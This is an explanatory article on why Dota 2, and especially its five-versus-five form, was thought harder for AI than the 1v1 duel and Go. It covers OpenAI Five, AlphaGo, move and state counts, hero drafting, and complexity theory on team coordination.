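# Why five-versus-five games were thought harder for AI than one-versus-one games and Go

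## The games, the claim and the main events

For decades researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games to measure progress. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the strongest players of Go, the classic board game in which top humans had stayed ahead of computers the longest. Researchers then turned to video games, especially StarCraft II and Dota 2, a game for two teams of five that Valve released in 2013. Many thought these games were a harder test than Go. Many also thought Dota 2 was far harder for AI with five players on each side (5v5) than with one (1v1). OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, built a 1v1 program in 2017 and a 5v5 system, OpenAI Five, in 2018 and 2019, so its project is well suited to testing both opinions.

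### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board, which game theorists call perfect information. Every position therefore has a definite value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, begins from this fact. In principle, a computer can find the value by searching all continuations, of which there are roughly $b^d$, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position and $d$ is the length of the game. Both games are too large for this in practice. Computers took longer to master Go because it has far more continuations and because it is hard to judge who is ahead in a Go position.

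AlphaGo got round both problems with neural networks. One network proposed promising moves, another estimated the value of a position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Looking ahead is easy in a board game because the program can try a move on an internal copy of the board and know exactly what position will result, while the real position doesn't change. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, writes that a chess or Go player has one opponent to outsmart and a board that changes only when somebody moves.

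### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams hold bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a large building called the Ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's Ancient. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and defensive towers stand along each one. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in a constant stream and attack any enemy they meet. The area between the lanes, called the jungle, contains neutral creatures that either team can kill for rewards.

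Each of the ten players controls one character, a hero, for the whole match. Heroes begin weak and grow by gaining experience and gold. Only the hero who strikes the killing blow on a creep earns its gold, so much of the early game consists of timing these "last hits". A player may also kill a dying creep on their own side to deny the opponent part of the reward. Gold buys items, which make the hero stronger or add new abilities. PC Gamer's *DOTA 2 preview*, written when the game was still new, explained that a base's defences are too strong to assault early on, so the heroes have to build themselves up first and then attack the towers in a group. A hero who dies returns after a delay, during which the other team has a numerical advantage.

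All this happens in real time and under a "fog of war", which means that a team sees only what lies near its own units and buildings. Because of this hidden information, players have to guess where the missing enemies are and what they are planning. But teammates share their vision, so the five heroes of a team receive almost identical observations, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) note in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the full technical account of OpenAI Five. Players therefore know almost everything about their own side except what their teammates intend to do next.

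Before the fighting starts, the teams choose their heroes from the hero pool in a stage called the draft. The pool held 113 heroes in August 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers*, and no two players may have the same hero. Some heroes are designed to carry the team late in the match and others to heal and protect, and a line-up can be good or hopeless depending on the opposing line-up. A public match that OpenAI staged in August 2018 illustrates how much the draft matters. OpenAI (2018) reported that its system won the series against five very strong players but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked it an awkward set of heroes.

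### The 1v1 form

Players had a one-on-one version of Dota 2 long before AI researchers took an interest. In 2013, Valve published rules for a small one-on-one side tournament alongside those for its yearly world championship, The International. Both players used the same hero, and the first to score two kills or destroy two towers won. The version that OpenAI's program played in 2017 was close to this. Both sides used Shadow Fiend, a fragile hero with a strong attack, and fought only in the middle lane. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* gives the most detailed account of the rules. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying the opponent's tower in that lane. If the game passes ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, with last hits and denies as the tiebreak.

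| | Full game (5v5) | 1v1 as played in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Five a side, each with one hero | One a side |
| Heroes | A draft from more than 100, no hero twice | Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend |
| Ground in play | Three lanes, the jungle and both bases | The middle lane |
| Goal | Destroy the enemy's Ancient | Two kills or one tower |
| Usual length | About 45 minutes | Tiebreak once the clock passes 10 minutes |
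| Off limits | Nothing | The jungle, runes (temporary power-ups), shrines, and the items Bottle, Soul Ring and Infused Raindrop |

OpenAI fairly said in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that it had followed standard tournament rules and added no simplifications for the AI, but the 1v1 format was already simpler than the full game. Crosbie, in *What OpenAI Victory in Dota 2 Means for the Future of eSports*, compared 1v1 to baseball's home-run derby, a sideshow that tests one skill in isolation. Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players* described the mode as practice for pure technique, without the actions of the other eight players. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that having the same hero on both sides also made the engineers' work easier, because the program has only one character to understand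 and can play either side in training.

The one-versus-one game is still complex. The players act in real time, and fog hides part of the lane. They compete for last hits, choose which items to buy, and bait each other into bad fights. A good opening includes "creep blocking", walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them so that the two waves meet closer to one's own tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of the 1v1 win, described even this form as a complex game with hidden information in which an agent must learn to plan and deceive.

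As the table shows, the 1v1 and 5v5 games differ in length, goal, map and hero pool as well as in the number of players. If a system needs a hundred times more training for 5v5, some of the increase may come from teamwork and some from matches lasting four times as long. A cleaner experiment would vary one of these differences at a time, for instance by playing five Shadow Fiends against five on the full map. The final version of OpenAI's 5v5 system also played a restricted form of the game, with 17 heroes and without items that give a player several units to control at once.

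### A strategy game or a battle arena?

OpenAI called Dota 2 a real-time strategy (RTS) game, while players usually call it a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA. The original Dota was an amateur modification of Warcraft III, an RTS game in which each player builds a base and commands an army, and Dota 2 inherited its controls and its view of the battlefield from above. Valve's *Press Release* (2010) advertised a blend of online RTS and role-playing action. A year later, Erik Johnson of Valve described the game to Digital Trends' *Dota 2 preview* as "an action RTS" with teams of five and one hero for every player. In the trade press, Graft (2010), in *'Action-RTS' Developers See Dota 2 As Profile-Raiser For Genre*, used "action-RTS" throughout and mentioned MOBA as another term for the same genre.

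The label matters mainly because it invites confusion with StarCraft II, the other video game AI laboratories took up in these years. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in the older sense. DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, opened it to researchers with the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), which describes a match as a sequence of gathering minerals and gas, constructing production buildings, raising an army and eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. The map is hidden here too, so players must send units to scout if they want to know the opponent's plans. The most popular competitive form is 1v1, but each player commands hundreds of units.

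In StarCraft II, 1v1 is the main event, with the whole economy and map in play, while in Dota 2 it is a side format with one lane and one hero per side. Vinyals and colleagues describe StarCraft II as a multi-agent problem on two levels, because the two players compete while the hundreds of units on each side have to work together. But one player directs a whole StarCraft army, whereas the five players on a Dota team each direct one hero and have to coordinate their decisions. This difference also affects how much a computer gains from speed. Irpan observed that a StarCraft program can use thousands of actions a minute to manage its army, while a single hero can benefit from only a limited number. Ranking games by the number of players on a side would therefore be a mistake.

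### How the programs learned

AlphaGo and the Dota 2 systems relied on reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its parameters so that choices that brought more reward become more likely.

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into a choice of action. In AlphaGo, it is a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. Berner and colleagues define it slightly differently for Dota 2, as a function from the whole history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The history matters because the fog hides enemies. An enemy who walked out of sight ten seconds ago is absent from the current observation but still in the game, so the policy needs a memory. In OpenAI Five, five copies of one network with such a memory played the five heroes.

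Self-play means training an agent by having it play against current and earlier copies of itself. AlphaGo's network first learned to imitate expert human moves, then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it wouldn't become good at beating only the latest one. OpenAI (2018), in the June post announcing OpenAI Five, reported that its system started from random parameters without human games and played 80% of its matches against itself and 20% against past versions. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and the supply of games never runs out.

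AlphaGo's self-play used the simplest reward, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. A shaped reward also gives credit for intermediate events that the designers expect to be useful. For OpenAI Five these included gaining gold and other wealth, kills and last hits, and the designers subtracted the other team's average reward. Shaping usually speeds up learning, but it also builds in human knowledge of the game, and an agent may raise its intermediate score without becoming more likely to win. Vinyals and colleagues gave researchers such a score for StarCraft II and wrote that it matched victory only "to some extent".

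Discounting settles how much a future reward counts now. The agent is trained to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly less than one. The closer $\gamma$ is to one, the longer the agent's horizon. A reward loses half its weight after $\ln 0.5 / \ln \gamma$ steps. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so a step lasted about 0.13 seconds. During training OpenAI raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which moved the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. That is very long by the standards of the time, and still short beside a full match. At 0.9997 a victory 45 minutes away counts for about a quarter of one per cent of its value, while a victory ten minutes away keeps about a quarter. From the first moves of a full match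 the final result is nearly invisible to the learner, which is one reason why shaped rewards were so attractive, and one respect in which a ten-minute duel is plainly easier to learn.

### The claim

OpenAI made its fullest comparison with board games in a post of 25 June 2018. It wrote that complex video games "start to capture the messiness and continuous nature of the real ...", and it hoped that systems able to master them would be highly general. It named four difficulties. Matches are long, at some 20,000 moves by OpenAI's count. Much of the state is hidden. A hero has a very large choice of actions at any moment, many of them aimed at a point on a continuous map. Describing the situation takes thousands of numbers, compared with a few hundred at most for a board. OpenAI added that the rules are enormous and that Valve changes them about every two weeks.

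Even within OpenAI, the claim had no single standard form. Teamwork is not among the four, and OpenAI discussed it further down, as a matter of how to divide rewards among the heroes. But in a speech that August, *OpenAI Five intro*, Greg Brockman, who led the project, listed teamwork first among the things that made Dota 2 a good training ground, ahead of real-time strategy, imperfect information and the number of combinations of heroes and items. Talking to The Outline later that month, he stressed time instead, saying that chess and Go are "very cerebral, but not continuous" and leave the player time to stop and think.

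The most widely read version of the claim came from Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and backers. On the night in August 2017 when the 1v1 program beat the former world champion Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive esports. The message, which Morris (2017) reported the next day, continued: "Vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go." It is not obvious whether Musk meant the full game of Dota 2, which the program had not played, or the duel between two Shadow Fiends, which nobody had argued was more complex than Go. Crosbie complained that the tweet obscured the actual achievement, and that seems fair.

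OpenAI was more careful. Five days after the match, it wrote that "1v1 is complicated, but 5v5 is an ocean of complexity", and that it would have to push the limits of AI further to solve the team game. By June 2018, it was calling 1v1 the "much-simpler solo variant".

The claim that 5v5 is harder than 1v1 is separate from the claim that games like Dota 2 are harder than Go. Either could be true without the other, and the 1v1 game could be easier than Go even if the team game is harder. Comparing 5v5 with 1v1 is easier because both use the same creeps, items and game engine, and one laboratory trained systems for each. Comparing Dota 2 with Go requires a common measure, such as the number of possible moves or the computation a system needs before it beats professionals, and the answer may well depend on which measure is used.

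Many researchers called these games harder because they thought existing methods would not be enough. Irpan wrote in 2017 that StarCraft and Dota 2 could not be solved with current approaches and needed new ideas. Vinyals and colleagues reported in the same month that standard learning agents made no significant progress on the full game of StarCraft II. OpenAI recalled in April 2019 that it had picked Dota 2 because the problem seemed out of reach of existing algorithms, and that it had expected to need sophisticated new ones. This prediction is more interesting than a count of moves because events could prove it wrong. Those events took a little over three years and include the StarCraft II matches that DeepMind made public in *AlphaStar* (2019).

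| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2016 | Silver and colleagues publish AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European Go champion |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 |
| 11 August 2017 | OpenAI's 1v1 program beats Dendi 2–0 on stage at The International |
| 25 June 2018 | OpenAI announces OpenAI Five after 5v5 wins over amateur teams |
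| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five beats a team of mostly current or former professionals 2–1 |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five loses both its matches at The International |
| 19 December 2018 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beats the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at StarCraft II (announced 24 January 2019) |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 |

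## Counting moves, states and line-ups

People who call Dota 2 harder than Go usually start by comparing how many choices a player has at each turn, how many turns a game lasts, and how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. OpenAI published such figures when it announced OpenAI Five in June 2018, and Berner and colleagues gave a revised set in their technical paper. The Dota 2 figures are for a single hero.

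| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per turn (2018 post) | 35 | 250 | about 1,000 |
| Choices per turn (technical paper) | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Decisions per game (2018 post) | under 40 | under 150 | 20,000 |
| Decisions per game (technical paper) | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values in one observation (2018 post) | about 70 | about 400 | 20,000 |
| Values in one observation (technical paper) | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |

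### Why the two sets of figures differ

The chess lengths probably differ because a "move" can mean a turn by one side or a turn by each side. Forty moves in the usual sense are 80 turns.

OpenAI first measured observations in board games by counting roughly one symbol per square of the board. Berner and colleagues instead counted the inputs to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later board-game program, which received several recent positions along with the current one. With this change, the ratio of Dota 2's observation size to Go's fell from fifty to one to less than three to one. The Dota 2 figure also depends on how the game is encoded. About 3,000 of its 16,000 values record the health of 189 units at each of the last 16 steps. A high-definition screen image would have contained some six million values, but OpenAI decided against using one because drawing the images would have multiplied the cost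 of training.

The number of choices per turn grew most, because Berner and colleagues counted something that OpenAI had left out. The 2018 figure of 1,000 valid actions comes with the remark "not counting the continuous parts", so casting a spell on the ground counts once, however many spots the player could aim at. The technical paper includes the spots. In its scheme a hero first picks a basic action such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and on average 8.1 of these were available in the matches against OG. The network also chooses a delay of zero to three frames (4 options), a target from a list of 189 units, and a point on a nine-by-nine grid (81 options). Each basic action uses only some of these settings:

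- Moving uses the delay and the grid, which gives 4 × 81 = 324 choices.
- Attacking uses the delay and the target, which gives 4 × 189 = 756.
- A spell aimed at a point near a chosen unit uses all three, which gives up to 4 × 189 × 81 = 61,236.

One spell of the last kind can add more possible actions than all of a hero's other options combined, which helps explain why the averages for different heroes range from 8,000 to 80,000. The delay multiplies every total by four, even though Berner and colleagues report that the network never learned to use it and that acting at once worked better.

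### From choices per turn to whole games

Applied to Go, the formula $b^d$ for the number of continuations gives

$$250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$$

and for one hero in Dota 2, with the lower figure from 2018,

$$1{,}000^{20{,}000} = 10^{60{,}000}.$$

A team of five heroes has $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible combinations of actions, or joint actions, at each moment. Over a match, that gives $10^{300{,}000}$ possible sequences, an exponent five times that for one hero. The Go figure includes both players' moves, so a strict comparison would also include the enemy team's actions, which would double the exponent.

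Most of the exponent comes from how often the program acts. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. If it had acted on every second frame, each hero would have made 40,000 decisions and the count would have been $10^{120{,}000}$, the square of the original. If it had acted on every frame, the count would have been $10^{240{,}000}$. The map, heroes and opponents would have been the same. OpenAI chose the interval to save computation and to bring the program's reactions closer to human ones. A shorter interval allows finer timing, though the gain is limited with one hero to control, as Irpan noted. It may also make training harder, since more steps separate an action from its reward, but that is a problem for the learning method, and a human player would never notice it. OpenAI Five issued only 150 to 170 actions a minute out of a possible 450, or roughly 7,000 in a 45-minute match.

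Go has no such setting, because the rules fix when a player moves.

These estimates depend heavily on how time and actions are divided up, as two groups in one laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent inadvertently showed. Both studied *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent mobile game very like Dota 2. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI*, estimated that the 5v5 game had $10^{1{,}500}$ possible sequences of actions, based on ten options and 1,500 actions per game. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated $10^{18{,}000}$ for the 1v1 game, based on a hundred options and 9,000 frames. Taken literally, these figures make the 1v1 game larger than the 5v5 game by a factor of $10^{16{,}500}$.

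### Counting states instead

One can avoid the clock by counting states, the distinct situations that can arise. By this measure Tencent's researchers got the expected order, with $10^{600}$ for 1v1 and $10^{20{,}000}$ for 5v5. Their arithmetic is doubtful, though. For 5v5, Wu and colleagues list ten heroes, 2,000 positions and ten conditions a hero may be in. These produce $10^{20{,}000}$ if one multiplies heroes by positions and puts the result in the exponent. That is how one counts a Go board, where each of the 361 points can be black, white or empty whatever the others are. A hero, however, stands in only one place. Ten heroes, each with 2,000 places and ten conditions, have

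$$(2{,}000 \times 10)^{10} \approx 10^{43}$$

arrangements. That is fewer than the $10^{50}$ states that *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes for chess. The real number must be far larger, because creeps, towers, gold and items all vary too, but the published calculation gives no idea how much larger. Tencent's later paper *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) then set the $10^{20{,}000}$ beside $10^{360}$ for Go. The Go number counts sequences of moves. Go's count of states is about $10^{170}$.

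Even a correct count would include many differences that don't matter. The *Dungeon Crawl* paper estimates that its turn-based, single-player game has at least $10^{14{,}000}$ states, against $10^{1{,}685}$ for StarCraft. Its formula, $70{,}000^{2{,}900}$, in effect counts the ways to scatter 2,900 things over 70,000 tiles, and most of those things don't affect the player's next step. Whether a task looks more complex than Go can also depend on whether we count states or paths. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) analyses a crafting task in the building game Minecraft with 43 actions and about 500 steps. The task has $10^{816}$ paths, far more than Go, but $10^{60}$ states, far fewer than Go, so a huge number of the paths must lead to the same states.

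In Dota 2, too, many of the available actions lead to nearly the same result. A hero walking to a tower can aim a little to the left or right and arrive at practically the same time. If a thousand options have only five distinguishable results, they amount to five options for the purpose of playing well. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2018 post that most actions in Dota 2 have only a minor effect, while almost every move in chess and Go is strategic.

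Researchers on board games exploited this long before Dota 2 existed. Go-Moku, or five-in-a-row, has up to $3^{225} \approx 10^{107}$ arrangements on a 15-by-15 board, many more than chess. Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens nevertheless established who wins two common variants under perfect play, in *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*. Allis (1994) explains the method in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, from which Berner and colleagues took their chess and Go figures. When the attacker threatens to complete a line, the defender can often block it on any of two or three squares, and the attack continues in the same way whichever one the defender takes. Allis therefore let the defender occupy all of them at once, which reduces a branching tree to a single line of play. If the attacker still wins, the attacker also wins against any single block, because extra stones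 never hurt their owner in the freestyle game.

Counting still has some value. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), games with more states are generally harder for humans and computers alike, and this is surely right among games of one family. Its example compares tic-tac-toe with Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, on a 19-by-19 board. Counts are less reliable for comparing games with different timing and different kinds of move.

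### What a better measure would count

A better measure would weigh decisions by what hangs on them. Suppose $V(s,a)$ is the chance of winning after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. One could take the difference between the best action and the action an ordinary player would choose, and add these differences up over a game:

$$\sum_t \left[ V(s_t, a_t^{\text{best}}) - V(s_t, a_t^{\text{ordinary}}) \right].$$

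Doubling the number of decisions per second would leave the sum about the same, because each decision would matter about half as much. Adding interchangeable options would leave it unchanged. The drawback is that estimating $V$ requires a very strong player, while the measure is meant to forecast how hard such a player will be to build.

OpenAI Five continually estimated its chance of winning, which gives some indication of how much a single choice can matter. During the draft against OG, the human team's first pick raised the program's estimate of its own chances from 52.8% to 65.1%. The pick was from at most 17 heroes, fewer options than a typical chess turn has, but it changed the estimate by about 12 percentage points, while walking a few steps in the wrong direction would hardly have changed it.

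One can also count levels of skill. Berner and colleagues rated their agents on TrueSkill, a scale computed from wins and losses, with random play set at 0. A gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins 80% of the time. The version that beat OG was rated 254, about thirty such steps above random play. This measure does not depend on frame rates or duplicate moves, but it is biased toward longer contests, because they give the better player more chances to come out ahead and this adds levels.

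For a program that learns by self-play, the time needed to simulate practice games also matters. OpenAI reported that the Dota 2 engine takes milliseconds to compute one step, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds. Unlike the exponents above, this roughly millionfold difference directly raises the cost of computing.

### Line-ups

The draft is easier to count honestly, because heroes come in whole numbers and swapping one for another really does change the game. The 1v1 match of 2017 allowed only one pairing. For OpenAI Five's 17 heroes, Irpan calculated

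$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} \times 2 = 9{,}801{,}792.$$

Here $\binom{17}{5} = 6{,}188$ is the number of ways to choose one team's five heroes, and $\binom{12}{5} = 792$ is the number of ways to choose the other team's from the remaining twelve. The final doubling seems unnecessary, because the product already counts swapping the two teams' heroes as a different line-up. It makes sense only if the count also includes something else, such as which team picked first. Berner and colleagues omit the doubling and get 4,900,896.

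| Hero pool | Possible line-ups, without doubling |
|---|---|
| 1v1 mirror match | 1 |
| 17 heroes (OpenAI Five in 2019) | 4,900,896 |
| 18 heroes (OpenAI Five in August 2018) | 11,027,016 |
| 40 heroes (Tencent's 2020 system) | 213,610,453,056 |
| 117 heroes (full Dota 2 pool in 2019) | about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |

With Irpan's doubling, the last figure becomes 4.5 × 10¹⁶. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives 1.56 × 10¹⁶ for a pool of 113, the size of Dota 2's when the 1v1 program beat Dendi. The number of line-ups grows roughly as the tenth power of the pool size, so doubling a large pool multiplies the number of line-ups by about a thousand.

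OpenAI's restricted pool allowed only 11 million line-ups, few enough to evaluate each one. In late June 2018, OpenAI had given its network an extra output that predicted the chance of winning. Before the public match that August, it realised that this prediction, taken at the very start of a game, could serve as a score for the line-up. It therefore created a fake opening frame for each line-up and had the network score them all.

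Once every finished draft has a score, the program can choose heroes by working backwards. The team with the last pick takes the hero that gives it the best score, so the program can work out the best choice one pick earlier, and so on back to the first pick. This method, called minimax, picks the hero with the best worst-case score, assuming the opponent also picks well. The whole feature took one week to build.

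In August 2018, after the first draft, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. Its estimate was 76.2% before the second game, which it also won, and 2.9% before the third, which it lost with a line-up the audience chose. Each estimate favoured the eventual winner, but three games are too few to judge their accuracy. The estimates reflect how OpenAI Five played, which isn't always how humans play. For example, it rated the hero Earthshaker low because it had trouble with the geometry of a spell that raises a wall.

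The method is impractical for 117 heroes. A computer scoring a million line-ups a second would need about 700 years to score them all, and Valve would change the heroes long before then. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Which Heroes to Pick?*, add that the standard shortcuts for skipping hopeless branches don't reduce the computation enough.

Their own solution shows that the number of possible line-ups is, by itself, a poor measure of difficulty. A draft, like Go, is a two-player game with perfect information, so they borrowed the approach of DeepMind's Go programs. One network learned to predict the winner from the ten heroes, using 30 million recorded matches of *Honor of Kings* with 95 different heroes. Those matches covered fewer than one in 80 million of the possible line-ups, so the network had to generalise from heroes and combinations it had seen. A second network and a tree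 search then chose the picks by exploring only promising continuations. Training the drafting system for a single match took about two hours on 2,400 processor cores and one graphics card, and each pick took about a second.

Chen and colleagues report that their method had a predicted win rate of 67.9% against always picking the available hero with the highest win rate when the predictor was trained on AI matches, and 60.0% when it was trained on human ones. These are the predictor's estimates for the finished line-ups, since nobody played the matches. Tencent needed a program that could already play the game to generate the AI matches. Choosing among $10^{15}$ line-ups is therefore manageable, but learning to play them all well is a separate problem, which OpenAI studied by training with larger hero pools.

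### The duel, the team game and Go

Counting works best for comparing 1v1 with 5v5, because both can use the same engine, interval between actions and list of actions. A ten-minute duel at OpenAI Five's rate contains 4,500 decisions, which gives $10^{13{,}500}$ possible action sequences for one player. A 45-minute match gives $10^{300{,}000}$ for a team. The exponent is about 22 times larger, a factor of 5 from the number of heroes multiplied by 4.4 from the length of the match. On a logarithmic scale, the longer match accounts for nearly half of this increase.

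The factor of five is an upper limit as well, because it counts every combination of the five heroes' actions separately. When the heroes are far apart, each can pick its best action without regard to the others, so the team has five lists of 1,000 options to consider instead of $10^{15}$ combinations. The combinations matter in a group fight, where a spell that holds an enemy in place is wasted unless a teammate strikes at that moment. A branching factor doesn't measure how often such moments occur in Dota 2, though complexity theory can describe how hard coordination gets in the worst case. OpenAI Five never searched the combinations, since each copy of its network chose actions for only one hero.

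Line-ups show the effect of team size more clearly. If the two players in a duel could choose different heroes from the pool of 17, there would be 17 × 16 = 272 possible pairings. With five players a side, the same pool allows 4.9 million line-ups. The team format therefore creates far more situations to learn, even without counting the larger map and longer match.

At 1,000 options per step, a single hero reaches $10^{360}$ continuations after 120 steps, which is 16 seconds of play. An AlphaGo-style search through individual moves would therefore face about as many possibilities in those 16 seconds as in a whole game of Go. That is a good reason to build a Dota 2 program without such a search, and OpenAI Five had none. But it is a poor reason to call the game harder than Go, because by the same arithmetic even the simple duel between two Shadow Fiends has $10^{13{,}500}$ continuations, far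 more than Go.

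## What complexity theory proves about teams

Counting continuations doesn't account for any structure that might make a large game easy. Complexity theorists instead measure how much time or memory a computer needs to find the best play, and how quickly that amount grows with the size of the game. They usually look at the worst case, the hardest position of each size. Several of their theorems compare single players with teams. In most of these, the problem moves into a harder complexity class when a side gains a second member, then stays in that class however many more join. How far these results apply to Dota 2 depends mainly on what the teammates can see and agree on.

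The theorems sort problems into classes. Roughly, each row below allows problems at least as hard as those in the row above.

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input size |
| CLS | Searches for something that must exist, where small improvements lead to it, though perhaps after very many steps |
| PPAD | Searches for something that must exist at the end of a path, where the steps need not be improvements |
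| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in the time allowed for P |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the input size |
| EXPTIME | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time |
| NEXP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with exponential memory |

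A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The complete problems for EXPTIME and for every class below it in the table provably lie outside P. The same is widely conjectured, but not proven, for the classes between P and EXPTIME.

### Go on a board of any size

A game must be defined for every size before it can have a complexity class, and Go can be extended this way by enlarging the board. In 1980, Lichtenstein and Sipser showed in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an $n$-by-$n$ board is PSPACE-hard.

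Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof that Go is PSPACE-hard starts from a game of logic. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false, one trying to make a given formula true and the other to make it false. Deciding who wins this game is PSPACE-complete. The proof turns any such formula into a Go position. White has an enormous group of stones whose survival decides the game, and Black has surrounded it except for one small gap. The gap leads into a network of narrow corridors with junctions. White picks the direction at some junctions and Black at others, and each choice sets a variable. A player who leaves the corridors loses within a few moves. A fast method for deciding who wins from any Go position would therefore also decide who wins any of these logic games.

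Robson later proved that Go under Japanese rules is complete for EXPTIME. Under Chinese rules no position may occur twice, which makes the problem harder because the players have to keep track of every earlier position. Robson asked whether this version is complete for EXPSPACE, and the question is still open after more than forty years. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves EXPSPACE-completeness for a variant in which the input includes a small circuit that recognises the positions already played.

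These classes are a poor guide to the order in which programs mastered the games. Generalised chess is also EXPTIME-complete, yet a computer beat the world chess champion 19 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The class also depends on rules that would change hardly any ordinary games of chess. As Bläser and Czerner recount, generalised chess drops to PSPACE with a draw rule that limits the length of a game, and rises to EXPSPACE if no position may recur.

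A real Go board has 19 lines each way, so a finite table of perfect moves exists in principle. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged that their theorem does not bear directly on the best play from an empty board, and the same caution applies to theorems about teams.

### Two teammates and a coin

A small game shows what a team can lose by failing to coordinate. Two teammates and an opponent each write down 0 or 1 without seeing the others' numbers. The team wins if the teammates' numbers match and differ from the opponent's.

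Suppose first that the teammates can toss a coin together, out of the opponent's sight, and both write down the result. The team then wins with probability 1/2, because the coin differs from whatever the opponent writes half the time. The team can't guarantee more, because an opponent who also tosses a fair coin beats matching answers half the time and mismatched answers every time.

Now suppose that the teammates have to choose independently. Let the first write 1 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. If the opponent writes 0, the team wins when both write 1, which has probability $pq$. If the opponent writes 1, the team wins with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The team can only count on the smaller of the two, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product:

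$$\min\{pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\} \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\sqrt{q(1-q)} \le \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14.$$

The last step holds because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The teammates achieve this value if they each choose at random with equal chances. So without the shared coin, the team wins half as often, even though its moves and goal are the same. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) proves both values for an equivalent game in which the team wins if three pennies match.

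The loss grows with the size of the team. If $n$ teammates all have to match, the same argument shows that a team without a shared coin gets at most $(1/2)^n$, while a team with one still gets 1/2. For a team of five, that is 1/32 against 1/2.

The best guarantee without a shared coin has a name. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium for a team that faces one opponent. Each member picks probabilities for their own actions, independently of the others, and together these make the team's worst-case result as good as possible:

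$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \min_{y}\ u(x_1,\dots,x_n,y),$$

where $x_i$ is the strategy of teammate $i$, $y$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the team's expected payoff. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, suggest security as an application, where one defender may control several units that can't communicate during an operation.

In the number game's team-maxmin equilibrium, both teammates choose each number with equal probability, and the value is 1/4. Von Stengel and Koller proved that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this one, but some are worse. Suppose both teammates always write 0 and the opponent always writes 0. The team never wins, but neither teammate can help by switching alone, since their numbers would no longer match, and the opponent has no reason to change. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with value 0. Two teammates who each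 improve their own play while taking the other's as given can get stuck in an equilibrium like this one.

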